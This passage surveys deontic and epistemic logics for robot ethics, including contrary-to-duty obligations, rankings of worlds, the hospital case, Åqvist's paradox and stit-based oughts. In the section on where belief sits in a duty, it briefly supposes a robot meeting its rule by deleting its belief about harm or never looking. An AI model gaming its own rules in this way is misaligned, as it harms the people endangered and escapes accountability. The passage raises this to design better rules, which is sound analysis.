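| ¬c → O¬a | c → O a | The robot ought not to collide, and ought to sound the alarm anyway. |

The top row follows the English most closely. By axiom K, O¬c and O(¬c → ¬a) yield O¬a. But c and c → Oa yield Oa, which contradicts O¬a by axiom D. The theorem prover Hyper found the contradiction in 0.03 seconds, or about 1.7 seconds including translation.

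The middle row is consistent because it loses the duty to sound the alarm after a collision. O¬c means that no collisions happen in ideal worlds, so O(c → a) follows from it automatically and doesn't tell the robot what to do after one. The only remaining duty about the alarm is O¬a, the duty not to sound it, so a robot that hit someone while following this encoding would stay silent.

Furbach and colleagues prefer the bottom row, which puts the obligation inside both conditionals, even though ¬c → O¬a follows from c and is therefore redundant. This formulation gives the robot its duty to sound the alarm, but O¬c and O a together yield O(¬c ∧ a), so every ideal world contains a false alarm. Philosophers call this the pragmatic oddity. In the original example, the thief is punished in an ideal world where he has stolen nothing.

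### Ranking worlds from best to worst

The most popular repairs use a conditional or dyadic obligation, O(φ | ψ), read as "given ψ, it ought to be that φ". Instead of dividing worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones, the designer ranks them. O(φ | ψ) is true when φ holds in the best of the worlds where ψ holds. Goble, in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic*, names Sven Danielsson, Bas van Fraassen and Bengt Hansson as pioneers of this use of rankings, which dates from the late 1960s and early 1970s. A sensible ranking for the alarm is:

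1. no collision, no alarm
2. no collision, but a false alarm
3. a collision with an alarm
4. a collision without an alarm

The best world has no collision, so the robot ought not to collide. The best world without a collision has no alarm, so O(¬a | ¬c) is true, and the best world with a collision has an alarm, so O(a | c) is true. Adding the fact that the robot has collided causes no contradiction, because a general duty to stay silent doesn't carry over to the case of a collision. The obligations are also independent, since the designer can remove any one and keep the others by reordering the worlds.

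A robot needs this repair most when all its options are harmful. In the hole example, if the human walks on, a program that discards every action that breaks a duty would discard going, waiting and blocking. With a ranking, the program can instead look for the best world that the robot can still reach. If a collision ranks above a fall, the best reachable world is the one where the robot blocks, so O(block | *walk*) is true, where *walk* means that the human walks on and the robot has only these three actions.

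The condition has to describe what the robot can no longer change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection by Judith DeCew, that a condition must be settled, not just true, before an unconditional duty follows. Suppose a robot is about to hit someone but still has time to brake. A program that treats the collision as given derives a duty to sound the alarm and not a duty to brake. Also, the best worlds with a collision all contain a collision, so O(c | c) is true. A program that took the robot's own plan to collide as the condition would therefore conclude that the robot ought to collide.

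Rankings also give a sensible result in the rescue case. If saving both people ranks above saving one, and saving one above saving nobody, then a robot that can save only one ought to save Ann or Bob, but has no duty to choose either in particular. Some designers may want the person left behind to keep a claim to rescue. Goble (2004), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II*, uses several rankings at once, each representing a different normative standard. One standard could require saving Ann and another saving Bob, without the two combining into a contradictory duty to save both.

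No logic of obligation determines the ranking itself. *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* proposes that anything better than something permitted is also permitted, but leaves open which kind of preference relation is most suitable. The robot's designer therefore has to decide whether a false alarm is better than a near miss with no alarm.

### The hospital case

Standard deontic logic works better where every agent does its duty, as in the hospital case of Bringsjord and colleagues. The case is set in an intensive care unit in an imagined 2020. Robot 1 could end a patient's life support to provide organs for five people on waiting lists, and robot 2 could delay another patient's expensive pain drug to save the hospital money. The researchers consider four codes, labelled J, J*, O and O*. The table describes the codes in words so that the label O is not confused with the obligation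 operator.

| Code | Robot 1 and the life support | Robot 2 and the drug | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| harsh | ought to end it | no duty | no |
| harsh, extended | ought to end it | ought to delay it | no |
| benevolent | no duty | ought not to delay it | no |
| benevolent, extended | ought not to end it | ought not to delay it | yes |

In the best outcome, both patients get their treatment. The researchers ask whether a program can prove this outcome from each code, and it can do so only from the extended benevolent code. They conclude that the best outcome is possible only under that code. This is too strong, because the proofs show only which code guarantees the outcome. The plain benevolent code also allows it, since robot 1 then has no duty about the life support and may well leave it on.

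The guarantee also depends on Bringsjord and colleagues' assumption that robots meet all their "stringent" obligations, meaning that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that φ, then it does see to it that φ. The proof uses this assumption to get from what the robots ought to do to what they actually do. A bug in a robot's motor controller could make the assumption false without affecting the proof. Errors can also enter earlier, when the ethical code is formalized. In the English version of the extended harsh code, robot 1 delays the drug, but in the formula, robot 2 does.

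When Furbach and colleagues encoded the case for Hyper, they replaced the agent operators with the ordinary obligation operator and left out the assumption about compliance, so their result concerns only ideal worlds. The program looks for a contradiction between the code and the statement that some permitted world lacks the best outcome. The search took 0.048 seconds, and translation took nearly all the rest of the running time. Pellet, another reasoning program, took about as long overall.

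A code that contradicts itself always passes this test, because adding another statement to a contradiction leaves a contradiction. If an administrator carelessly wrote a code that required robot 1 both to end the life support and not to end it, Hyper would report that the code guaranteed both the best outcome and the worst one. The original proofs have the same problem. Users should therefore first check that the code is consistent, which Furbach and colleagues list as a separate task for the prover.

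The danger is realistic, since a Chisholm set becomes contradictory as soon as someone breaks the primary duty. Bringsjord and colleagues let robots perform only actions that a program has proved permissible, but their method makes no provision for situations in which someone has already done wrong. They expect that humans working with the robots will sometimes fail in their duties, and they name contrary-to-duty obligations as a challenge that their logic does not yet handle.

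### Computing a ranking from rules

Writing a full ranking by hand is impractical for a robot with thousands of possible actions, so Claßen and Delgrande compute one from a short list of rules. They use the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. In this language, a situation is the sequence of actions performed so far. Their method suits a household robot with two rules about an antique vase: do not touch it, and if you touch it, do so gently.

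The program first looks for rules whose condition the robot cannot fulfil while obeying the whole list. The gentleness rule is one, since a robot that obeys both rules never touches the vase. The program puts these rules on a second list and repeats the process on that list, continuing until no rules remain. An action that obeys the full list gets rank 0, one that obeys only the second list gets rank 1, and so on. Leaving the vase alone has rank 0, touching it gently rank 1 and touching it roughly rank 2. The program adds up the ranks over a whole plan, so an ordinary planner can search for the plan with the lowest total.

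Adding the ranks is questionable because they express only an order. The sum makes two gentle touches count as much as one rough one, and nothing in the rules justifies that.

The ranks are sometimes wrong too. Claßen and Delgrande give the rules that one ought not to eat with one's hands, but ought to eat pizza with one's hands. Their method ranks eating pizza properly below eating other food properly, which implies that one ought not to eat pizza in general. They attribute this to the underlying technique, which logicians designed for reasoning about what is normal, not what is right. A care robot could have the same fault. Given the rules "when lifting, grip loosely" and "when lifting a patient, grip firmly", it would rank even a perfect lift of a patient below doing nothing.

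Their treatment of Chisholm's original example has another fault. In that example, you ought to help your neighbours, and you ought to tell them you are coming if and only if you will help. Telling them and then helping has rank 0. But helping without telling them gets the same rank as not helping and not telling them, so an agent that forgot to announce its visit has no reason to go. The method also gives rank 1 to both a false alarm and a collision with an alarm when applied to the collision rules, so once the alarm is sounding, the robot has no reason to avoid the collision. The handwritten ranking above avoids this by treating a false alarm as better than a collision with an alarm.

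### Actions that create obligations

Duties also begin and end as the robot acts. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, model this without ranking situations. They define obligation as standard deontic logic does, but with accessible situations in place of ideal worlds. They add axioms that specify how each action changes which situations are accessible.

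In their example, unlocking a door creates an obligation to get it locked again. Locking it replaces that obligation with one to notify a manager, and notifying the manager ends that one. Walking to the door changes no obligations. The system also includes regression, a procedure that converts a question about what is obligatory after a series of actions into a question about the initial situation. A program can answer that question without simulating the series.

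Kalala and colleagues state a correctness theorem with three parts: an obligation-producing action creates its obligation, an obligation ends when the required state comes about, and otherwise it persists. They omit the proof of the first part for lack of space. As worded, the first two parts can contradict each other. If an action creates an obligation that is already in force, and the required state holds after the action, the theorem implies that this state is both obligatory and not obligatory. The proof of the second part covers only actions that create no obligation, so the theorem needs the same restriction.

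An obligation ends once the required state holds. This rule suits a duty to rescue, which is over once the human is safe, but not a standing duty not to harm. If that duty were written as the obligation "the human is unharmed", it would lapse after the robot's first harmless action.

A duty to rescue raises a different problem, because obligations in this system arise from the actions of the agent that bears them. The robot at the hole instead acquires its duty because a human walks towards danger. A designer could treat detecting her as the action that creates the duty, but then a robot that never looked would never have a duty to rescue anyone. Kalala and colleagues leave violations and contrary-to-duty obligations to future work, so the system does not yet cover what the robot should do if it reaches her too late.

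## Joining belief and obligation in one formula

B_r[a]*harm* describes what a robot expects, and O¬*harm* describes its duty. A rule about what the robot ought to do when it expects harm needs both operators in the same formula. Their order matters because a robot can obey some versions of the rule by keeping its camera off so that it never comes to expect harm.

### DEAL and a rule from belief to duty

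An early language for such rules is DEAL (deontic epistemic action logic). In *Deontic logic and computer-supported computer ethics*, van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2002) built it by combining existing logics of obligation, knowledge, belief and seeing to it. They designed it for questions about privacy and access to information, not for robots. A typical formula, O[a stit]K_b φ, means that agent a ought to see to it that b knows that φ. They noted that logicians had hardly studied formulas that mix operators in this way, and they left open how the operators interact. DEAL can therefore express a rule linking a belief to a duty, but a designer has to supply the rule.

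Wiegel, in *SophoLab*, his doctoral thesis of 2007, supplied one, which he and Jan van den Berg used again in a 2009 article:

B_i(Good φ) → O([i stit]φ)

Good φ means that φ is morally good, where φ can be a situation or an act. The whole formula means that if agent i believes φ to be morally good, i ought to see to it that φ.

Wiegel offers the formula only as a demonstration, and warns that it may be neither true nor a desirable property of an artificial agent. The warning is justified, because under this rule an agent has a duty to do every good thing it can think of, including things far beyond its power. If it believes that saving Ann and saving Bob are both good, it ought to save both, and if no world allows this, the duties contradict each other. False beliefs also create actual duties, not just beliefs about duties. If a robot's database wrongly lists locked fire doors as good, the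 formula implies that the robot ought to lock them.

### How Wiegel put such rules into a program

Wiegel used JACK, a Java toolkit, to build a belief-desire-intention agent, a type of program based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. In JACK, a belief is a row in a table, a desire is an event that the program can post when its beliefs change, and an intention is a plan it selects to handle the event. JACK has nothing equivalent to the obligation operator O, so Wiegel had to construct obligations from the other parts.

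For the command not to kill, Wiegel started with the rule that if an agent believes it ought not to bring about φ, it desires not to bring about φ and so forms the intention not to. This was difficult to program because an agent can have a plan for shooting someone but not for "not killing", and nobody can list all the acts that would count as killing. Wiegel concluded that the command is about outcomes, so he gave each plan a condition that compares the states it may bring about with a list of forbidden states. This is close to discarding an action a when B_r⟨a⟩*harm* is true. The condition can exclude a plan only if the program predicts that the plan may lead to a forbidden state.

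Wiegel tested the approach on applications for life insurance, where applicants, doctors and clerks have different rights to see medical data. He represented an obligation as a plan that starts when someone requests information or when the data change. For example, a worsening test result starts a plan to inform the patient. In the basic version an agent can't ignore an obligation. An extended version has a higher-level plan for choosing between conflicting obligations.

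Wiegel reports that he could implement all the moral concepts he needed. The plans were simple, usually with one to four variables in their conditions, but he found it hard to keep track of how they triggered one another. He gives no error rates and doesn't compare the agents with an ordinary access-control program, so he gives no evidence that they protected privacy better than such a program would.

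In a proposition submitted with the thesis, he claims that combined modal logics are excellent for modelling moral behaviour but "of little use" for implementing it. His program runs a plan when the data meet a condition and proves nothing about O, so the programmer has to decide exactly what a formula requires before writing any code.

### Four places for the belief

The harm version of Wiegel's rule, B_r[a]*harm* → O¬do(a), is one of at least four ways to combine a belief about harm with a duty not to act.

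| Name | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| conditional duty | B_r[a]*harm* → O¬do(a) | If r believes that a does harm, r ought not to do a. |
| duty of coherence | O(B_r[a]*harm* → ¬do(a)) | It ought to be that, if r believes that a does harm, r does not do a. |
| believed duty | B_r O¬do(a) | r believes that it ought not to do a. |
| plain duty | O¬do(a) | r ought not to do a. |

The plain duty doesn't mention belief, so a designer would normally make it depend on the facts: [a]*harm* → O¬do(a). This is an objective ought, which applies whether or not the agent knows the facts. The conditional duty is a belief-relative ought, which depends on what the agent believes.

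If the robot about to push open a door believes that someone is standing behind the door, then under the conditional duty it ought not to push. The duty of coherence doesn't imply this, because in standard deontic logic O q doesn't follow from O(p → q) and p. The robot can comply with the duty of coherence either by leaving the door shut or by not having the belief. Dropping the belief is reasonable if a second look shows that the "person" is a coat on a hook. But a program that can edit its own tables could also comply by deleting the belief, and a robot could comply in advance by never looking.

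Van den Hoven and Lokhorst ask whether people may alter what they know so that nobody can hold them accountable for what they do. The duty of coherence permits a robot to do this. The conditional duty doesn't prevent it either, since a robot acquires that duty only if it forms the belief.

A conditional obligation based on a ranking of worlds, O(¬do(push) | B_r[push]*harm*), holds the belief fixed, so the robot can't comply by dropping it. But it can give the wrong answer if worlds are ranked only by their outcomes. Among the worlds where the robot believes that pushing does harm, the best is probably one where it is mistaken and pushes anyway, because nobody gets hurt and the robot finishes its work. The robot would then have a duty to push. To avoid this, the ranking has to reflect what the robot expects, as it does in logics that compute obligations from probabilities.

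A program can use only the duties that the robot believes it has. If the robot believes the rule [push]*harm* → O¬do(push), and believes [push]*harm*, then by axiom K for belief it also believes O¬do(push). However, B_r O φ does not imply O φ. Even if the robot is right about who is behind the door, it can be wrong about its duty, for instance because a programmer entered the wrong rule. It also needs a mechanism for acting on the belief, such as Wiegel's chain or a rule that leads from a believed duty to an intention.

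### False belief and culpable ignorance

Suppose the robot pushes the door in three situations. In one, a false alarm, it believes someone is behind the door, but nobody is. In the other two, someone is there and the robot has no belief about it, either because it didn't use its working camera or because no sensor could have detected the person. The table shows whether the robot breaks each duty.

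| | False alarm | Did not look | Could not have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| conditional duty | yes | no | no |
| duty of coherence | yes | no | no |
| believed duty | only in its own view | no | no |
| plain duty, based on the facts | no | yes | yes |

Most people would criticise the robot, or its manufacturer, in the first two situations and excuse it in the third. None of the four formulas gives this result. Under the belief-based ones, a robot is not at fault for failing to look, while under the plain duty it is at fault for something it could not have discovered. The plain duty also permits a robot to push a door into someone it believes to be there, as long as that belief is false.

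### Duties to find out

In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan distinguish ignorance that excuses inaction from ignorance that doesn't. A doctor who hasn't heard that her neighbour is ill has no obligation to treat him. But a hospital can't plead ignorance when a patient is having a heart attack, because it has an obligation to be aware of her condition at all times. A robot that works among people is more like the hospital, because it too has an obligation to stay aware of them.

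The simplest remedy is to require an action: O(do(push) → *looked*), where *looked* means that the robot has checked behind the door. A program can easily test this. But a robot that looks through a dirty lens also complies, so a designer may prefer a duty about the resulting belief:

([push]*harm* ∧ *detectable*) → O B_r[push]*harm*

Under the new rule, if pushing does harm and the robot could have detected this, the robot ought to believe that pushing does harm. Adding this rule to the duty of coherence gives the right answer in all three situations. When the robot has failed to look, the rule yields O B_r[push]*harm*. Together with O(B_r[push]*harm* → ¬do(push)), this implies O¬do(push) by axiom K, so a robot that pushes breaks a duty. If the harm was undetectable, the rule doesn't apply and the robot is excused. In the false alarm, a robot that pushes still breaks the duty of coherence.

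Adding the rule to the conditional duty achieves less. A robot that failed to look doesn't have the belief, so the duty not to push doesn't follow. Its only fault is lacking that belief, and pushing the door into a person doesn't count as a further fault.

### Åqvist's paradox

It may seem more natural to require the robot to *know* about the harm, but in standard deontic logic this has an absurd consequence:

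1. K_r *harm* → *harm*, because knowledge implies truth.
2. O(K_r *harm* → *harm*), because every logical truth is obligatory.
3. O K_r *harm* → O *harm*, by axiom K.
4. So if the robot ought to know that the human comes to harm, the human ought to come to harm.

Lennart Åqvist published this paradox in 1967. In the usual example, which McNamara (2010) gives in *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)*, a guard ought to know that someone is robbing his bank, from which it follows that someone ought to be robbing it. If the designer has also written O¬*harm*, the two obligations contradict each other by axiom D.

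The paradox affects the rules that DEAL was designed to express. Wiegel considers a doctor's duty to inform her patient of any fact φ about him. He writes this as O[d stit]K_p φ, where d is the doctor and p the patient. If she sees to it that he knows φ, then he knows φ, and so φ is true. It follows that if she ought to tell him about his tumour, he ought to have a tumour. Wiegel's program avoids the paradox only because it never makes such inferences. It sends the patient a message, and its tables don't distinguish knowledge from belief.

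A duty to know *whether* the human comes to harm, O(K_r *harm* ∨ K_r ¬*harm*), avoids the conclusion that she ought to come to harm. But combined with O¬*harm*, it implies O K_r ¬*harm*, because no harm occurs in any ideal world and so the robot knows in all of them that she is safe. The robot at the door would therefore have a duty to know that she is safe even when it is crushing her foot.

Replacing K_r with B_r blocks the original derivation at step 1, since B_r *harm* → *harm* is not a logical truth. This is why the duty to find out, as stated above, uses belief. Using belief has two drawbacks. A robot can satisfy O B_r *harm* by a lucky guess, or by assuming that there is someone behind every door, so the duty no longer requires good evidence. Also, O B_r *harm* and O¬*harm* together imply O(B_r *harm* ∧ ¬*harm*), so the robot ought to have a false belief.

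Belief also allows duties to believe falsehoods, unless the designer adds the fact as a condition. For knowledge, Li, in *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics*, argues that any adequate logic should include the principle O K_r φ → φ, because nobody can have a duty to know something false. But adding it as an axiom causes trouble if knowledge also satisfies axiom 4, so that an agent that knows something knows that it knows it:

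1. The principle applies to every statement, including K_r φ, so O K_r K_r φ → K_r φ.
2. By axioms T and 4, K_r K_r φ and K_r φ are equivalent.
3. Therefore O K_r φ → K_r φ.

An agent would then know everything it ought to know, so a guard who slept through a robbery could not have failed a duty to know about it.

Li's solution, which generalises an idea of Risto Hilpinen's, treats knowledge as true belief and applies the obligation operator only to the belief. "The guard ought to know about the robbery" then means that there is a robbery and that the guard ought to believe there is one. This makes O K_r φ → φ valid without the unwanted consequence, and it doesn't imply that there ought to be a robbery. However, it has both drawbacks of using belief. In Li's own model of the example, the guard in the ideal world believes there is a robbery when there isn't one.

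A designer who keeps separate operators for knowledge and belief, as DEAL does, also has to avoid the result that an agent can never be wrong in believing it knows something. *Doxastic Arrogance Paradox* (Wiśniewski, 2026) identifies sources of this result other than axiom 5 for knowledge, so giving up that axiom may not be enough.

### Obligations that depend on knowledge

Pacuit and colleagues avoid Åqvist's paradox by putting the knowledge operator outside the obligation. In their logic, an agent is obliged to do something only if it knows that doing so is best.

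Their models consist of histories, as in stit theory. An agent sees only some of the events in a history. For the rest, it notices only that time has passed. It knows φ if φ is true in every possible history that matches what it has seen. Each history also has a value. Best(a), which they write G(a), is true when all the most valuable continuations of the events so far include action a. Agent i has a knowledge-based obligation to do a when i knows that Best(a) is true, written K_i Best(a), and only i can do a.

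In the main example, Uma is a doctor and her neighbour Sam may be ill. The table lists the values used in the proof.

| | Sam is ill | Sam is well |
|---|---|---|
| Uma treats him now | 2 | 1 |
| Uma does nothing for now | 1 | 2 |

(Treating a healthy man scores lower because it embarrasses the doctor. Elsewhere they give values that attach no cost to delay, so treating Sam in ten years would be as good as treating him today. Those values would not oblige Uma to act at once.)

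Sam is ill, so treating him is best. But what Uma has seen is also compatible with his being well, in which case doing nothing is best. She doesn't know that treating him is best, so she has no obligation. Then Sam's daughter Ann tells her that he is ill. The model contains no history in which Ann says this falsely, so Uma can rule out that he is well, and she becomes obliged to treat him.

Ann has an obligation too. She knows that Sam is ill, that Uma doesn't know it and that Uma would treat him if she knew. All the best histories therefore include Ann's message. If Ann had good reason to believe that Uma would do nothing, she would have no obligation to tell her. Pacuit and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that everyone is ethical, that everyone knows this, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

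A robot's camera supplies information, as Ann does, but unlike her it makes mistakes. If the camera reports a person who isn't there in even one possible history, such a report doesn't give the robot knowledge. A robot with fallible sensors would therefore rarely have a knowledge-based obligation to rescue anyone.

Pacuit and colleagues define a default obligation, B_i Best(a), which depends only on the most plausible histories that match what the agent has seen. In their example, Uma is about to inject the drug that usually works best, but a nurse knows that the patient is allergic to it. Uma has a default obligation to give the usual drug, and the nurse has an obligation to tell her about the allergy. Once the nurse tells her, Uma's obligation switches to the alternative drug. New information can't cancel a knowledge-based obligation in this way, because it only rules out histories, and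 an action that is best in all of them is still best in those that remain. Grossi, Kooi and colleagues later developed a logic for how obligations change as agents learn more, in *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation*.

A robot can have default obligations even if its camera is sometimes wrong, but it is still excused if it doesn't look. Pacuit and colleagues do not formalize the case of a hospital that cannot use ignorance as an excuse. They consider it a problem of designing procedures, rewards and punishments so that the staff always know whom to treat.

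The definition can also leave every member of a group without an obligation to act, even when one of them should. Pacuit and colleagues discuss the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, when, according to the account they quote, at least 38 people saw or heard part of the attack. In the best histories somebody calls the police, but it need not be any particular neighbour, so no neighbour could believe that their own call was part of every best history, and none had even a default obligation to call. They present this as an explanation of why nobody acted. It would be a dangerous rule for robots, because if two robots could each pull a person away from a hole, neither would be obliged to.

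A single agent can also lack an obligation when the best action depends on something it can't find out. In Frank Jackson's example of the three drugs, drug A would probably bring relief, while one of B and C would cure the patient and the other would kill. The best action is to give the cure, but the doctor doesn't know which drug that is. She therefore has no knowledge-based obligation to give any of them. Worse, Pacuit and colleagues count an action as permissible only if at least one of the best histories includes it, so she knows that drug A, the safe choice, is not permissible. Their definition uses only the order of the histories' values, so it can't represent how much better probable relief is than an even chance of cure or death.

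## Deriving obligations from the believed value of outcomes

A rule such as "if you believe that an action does harm, do not do it" covers only the harms its designer foresaw, and two such rules can conflict. Instead of writing any such rules, a designer can assign a value to each possible future, and the program works out what the agent ought to do from those values and from what the agent knows or believes.

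### Choices, futures and values

The basic version is the deontic stit logic in John Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). As in other stit theories, an agent's choices divide the histories that run through a moment into choice cells. Horty also assigns each history a numerical value. One choice is at least as good as a second if, whatever the other agents do, every history the first allows has at least as high a value as every history the second allows. The first dominates the second if the second is not also at least as good as the first. The optimal choices are those that no other choice dominates.

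The objective ought O_obj φ, read "r objectively ought to see to it that φ", is defined to be true when every optimal choice guarantees φ.

For the robot at the hole, we can define the value of a history as the negative of its severity for the human. The table assumes that blocking always causes a collision and that the human stops only if she has noticed the hole.

| Choice | She has noticed | She has not noticed |
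|---|---|---|
| go | 0 | −10 |
| wait | 0 | −10 |
| block | −4 | −4 |

If she has not noticed, blocking dominates the other two choices, so the robot objectively ought to block. If she has noticed, going and waiting are both optimal. The robot then ought not to block, but it has no duty to go or to wait, because neither action occurs in both optimal choices.

Dominance is a demanding test. Suppose she has seen the hole but is still deciding whether to step over it when the robot acts. Blocking is better if she walks on and worse if she turns aside, and no choice dominates any other. All three choices are therefore optimal, so the robot has no duty either to block or not to block.

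### Three bets on a hidden coin

The objective ought depends on facts that the robot may not know, such as whether the human has noticed the hole. Horty devised three puzzles that show why adding a knowledge operator, so that the robot is bound only by K_r O_obj φ, does not solve this problem. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) retells them as bets on a coin lying covered on a table. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet pays €10 and a wrong one pays nothing. The puzzles differ only in what the agent gets for refraining.

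| Refraining pays | What the agent knows about its objective ought | What seems right |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | It ought to bet. | Betting is optional. |
| €10 | It does not know that it ought to refrain. | It ought to refrain. |
| €0 | It ought to win. | It can't be obliged to win. |

When refraining pays €5, the best choice is to bet on the side the coin shows, whichever it is. The agent therefore knows that it ought to bet, although it may end up with nothing. When refraining pays €10, a correct bet is just as good, so refraining is never the only optimal choice. The agent therefore has no duty to refrain, although refraining guarantees the €10. When refraining pays nothing, the agent knows that it ought to win but has no way to win knowingly.

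Horty's solution, published in 2019, relies on action types, which make betting on heads the same type of action whichever way the coin lies. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that his models do not let an agent know which action it is performing, and that one of his conditions would need infinitely many axioms. They use an alternative they had outlined in 2018 in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*. The agent can tell betting on heads from betting on tails, but it can't tell betting on heads when the coin shows heads from betting on heads when it shows tails. The logic groups the cases that the agent can't tell apart and compares the groups.

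This gives the knowledge-based ought, also called the subjective ought. One choice is at least as good as another, as far as the agent knows, if it is at least as good in every situation the agent can't rule out. O_know φ is true when every choice that is undominated in this comparison guarantees φ in all those situations. The knowledge-based obligation of Pacuit and colleagues instead requires the agent to know that one particular action is best.

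If refraining pays €5, it does not dominate either bet, and neither bet dominates it, so betting is optional. If refraining pays €10, it dominates both bets, because it pays at least as much as a bet whichever side of the coin is up, and more if the bet is wrong, so the agent ought to refrain.

If refraining pays nothing, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list all three choices as optimal, which is a mistake by their own definition. Betting on heads pays €10 or nothing, so it dominates refraining, which always pays nothing. The agent therefore ought to bet, but not on either side in particular. This answer is better than theirs because the bet is free, and it preserves their main point that the agent has no duty to win.

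### The anaesthetist

The knowledge-based ought treats a remote possibility just like a likely one. To take account of the difference, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen added a doxastic ought in their 2021 logic ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). They give the agent probabilities and compute an expected value for each choice a:

EV(a) = the sum, over all histories h, of P(h | r does a) × value(h)

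O_dox φ is true when every choice with the highest expected value guarantees φ, in all the situations the agent can't rule out.

In the example, an anaesthetist's patient has recently eaten, although his chart suggests that he has not. The anaesthetic prepares him for surgery if he has fasted (value 1) but kills him if he has eaten (−1). Withholding it leaves him unprepared but alive in both cases (0). The model has eight moment-history pairs. The four in which he has fasted have probability 0.9/4 each, and the four in which he has eaten have probability 0.1/4 each. If she gives the anaesthetic, two pairs remain possible, with probabilities 0.225 and 0.025, so the chance that he has fasted is 0.225/0.25, or 90%. The chance is also 90% if she withholds it, by the same calculation.

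| Choice | He has fasted (90%) | He has eaten (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| give the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| withhold it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three oughts now come apart:

| | If he has fasted | If he has eaten |
|---|---|---|
| objective ought | give it | withhold it |
| knowledge-based ought | no duty either way | no duty either way |
| doxastic ought | give it | give it |

In the story, the patient has eaten. The doctor does what she doxastically ought to do, and in doing so she violates her objective duty and kills him. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen regard the doxastic ought as part of a good reason to excuse her.

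The result depends heavily on the values. If a successful preparation counts as 1 and a death as −1, giving the anaesthetic is the better choice whenever the chance that he has fasted is above 50%, which would be far too low a standard in a real hospital. If that chance is 90%, the doctor ought to withhold the drug when a death is more than nine times as bad as a successful preparation is good. If a death counts as −100, she ought to withhold it unless she is more than 99% sure that he has fasted. In practice she could also ask him when he last ate, but the model does not include that choice.

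The logic also doesn't represent everything needed to excuse the doctor. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen represent the misleading chart with a conditional belief: if the doctor learned that the patient had fasted, she would believe that he had fasted and that she objectively ought to give the anaesthetic. But a doctor who never opened the chart would have the same conditional belief. If she assumed that nine patients in ten have fasted, every formula in the argument for excusing her would still hold, because the probabilities represent how confident she is but not whether her confidence is justified. A later paper, *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022), adds intention to knowledge, belief and obligation to distinguish several modes of responsibility.

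### Which oughts imply which

The doxastic ought obeys the same KD45 axioms as belief. By axiom D, an agent never doxastically ought to do both one thing and its opposite. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen also prove several principles that matter to a designer:

- If an agent doxastically ought to see to it that φ, it has a choice by which it would knowingly see to it that φ. The objective ought lacks this property, as the bet that the agent ought to win shows.
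- An agent always knows what it doxastically ought to do, and also knows when it has no such duty. A program can therefore compute its doxastic duties from its own data.
- If an agent knows that φ is settled, meaning that φ is true on every history still open, then it doxastically ought to see to it that φ.

The principle about settled facts has an awkward consequence. If the robot knows that the human has already fallen, every choice it has guarantees that she has fallen, so it "ought" to see to it that she has. This extends the old rule that logical truths are obligatory so that it also covers known facts. A designer can avoid this consequence by counting φ as a duty only if φ is false in some history that is still open, as the deliberative stit requires.

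Neither the objective nor the doxastic ought implies the other, as the case of the patient who has eaten shows. The doxastic ought does not imply the knowledge-based ought either, since the doctor doxastically ought to give the anaesthetic but has no knowledge-based duty to.

The knowledge-based ought does not imply the doxastic one, and the two can even conflict. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen show this by changing the example. If the patient has fasted, giving the drug is worth 2 and withholding it is worth 1. If he has eaten, both are worth 0. Giving it is at least as good in both cases and better in one, so the doctor has a knowledge-based duty to give it. But in this version her probabilities depend on what she does. She thinks the chance that he has eaten is 90% if she gives the drug and 10% if she withholds it. The expected value is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for giving it and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for withholding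 it, so she doxastically ought to withhold it.

This is a bad reason to withhold a drug, because nothing she does now can change what he ate an hour ago. Like conditional belief, the formula for expected value treats evidence as if it were an effect, so a robot that usually blocks only people in danger might prefer to wait, because waiting is evidence that the person is safe. The designer can prevent this by requiring that anything the robot's choice can't affect have the same probability whichever choice it makes. If every possibility also has a probability above zero, a dominated choice never has the highest expected value, so the knowledge-based ought implies the doxastic ought.

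The knowledge-based ought can't contradict the objective one in this way. Suppose the agent has a knowledge-based duty to see to it that φ, and consider any objectively optimal choice. If that choice is undominated as far as the agent knows, it guarantees φ. If it is dominated, some undominated choice is at least as good in every situation the agent can't rule out, including the actual one. That choice is then also objectively optimal, and it guarantees φ. Either way, some objectively optimal choice guarantees φ, so the agent can't have an objective duty to prevent φ.

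Yet a theorem prover that used the published axioms could not derive this result. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove their axioms complete for a wider class of models, in which each kind of ought may have its own set of values. In such a model, blocking could be better by the objective values and waiting better by the knowledge-based values. The axioms therefore include no principle linking one ought to another. The axioms are decidable, so a program can always determine whether a formula follows from them.

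### Ten miners and two shafts

The anaesthetist has only two choices, and what expected value adds is clearer in a case with a safe third option. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane discussed such a case in 2010. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Floodwater is coming, and they have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, and blocking the wrong one drowns them all. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner drowns.

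| Choice | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected number saved at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Most people agree that the rescuers should block neither shaft, and this is also what the doxastic ought requires when the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft. If p is the probability that they are in shaft A, blocking A saves 10p miners in expectation. Blocking neither saves nine, so blocking A is better only when p is above 90%.

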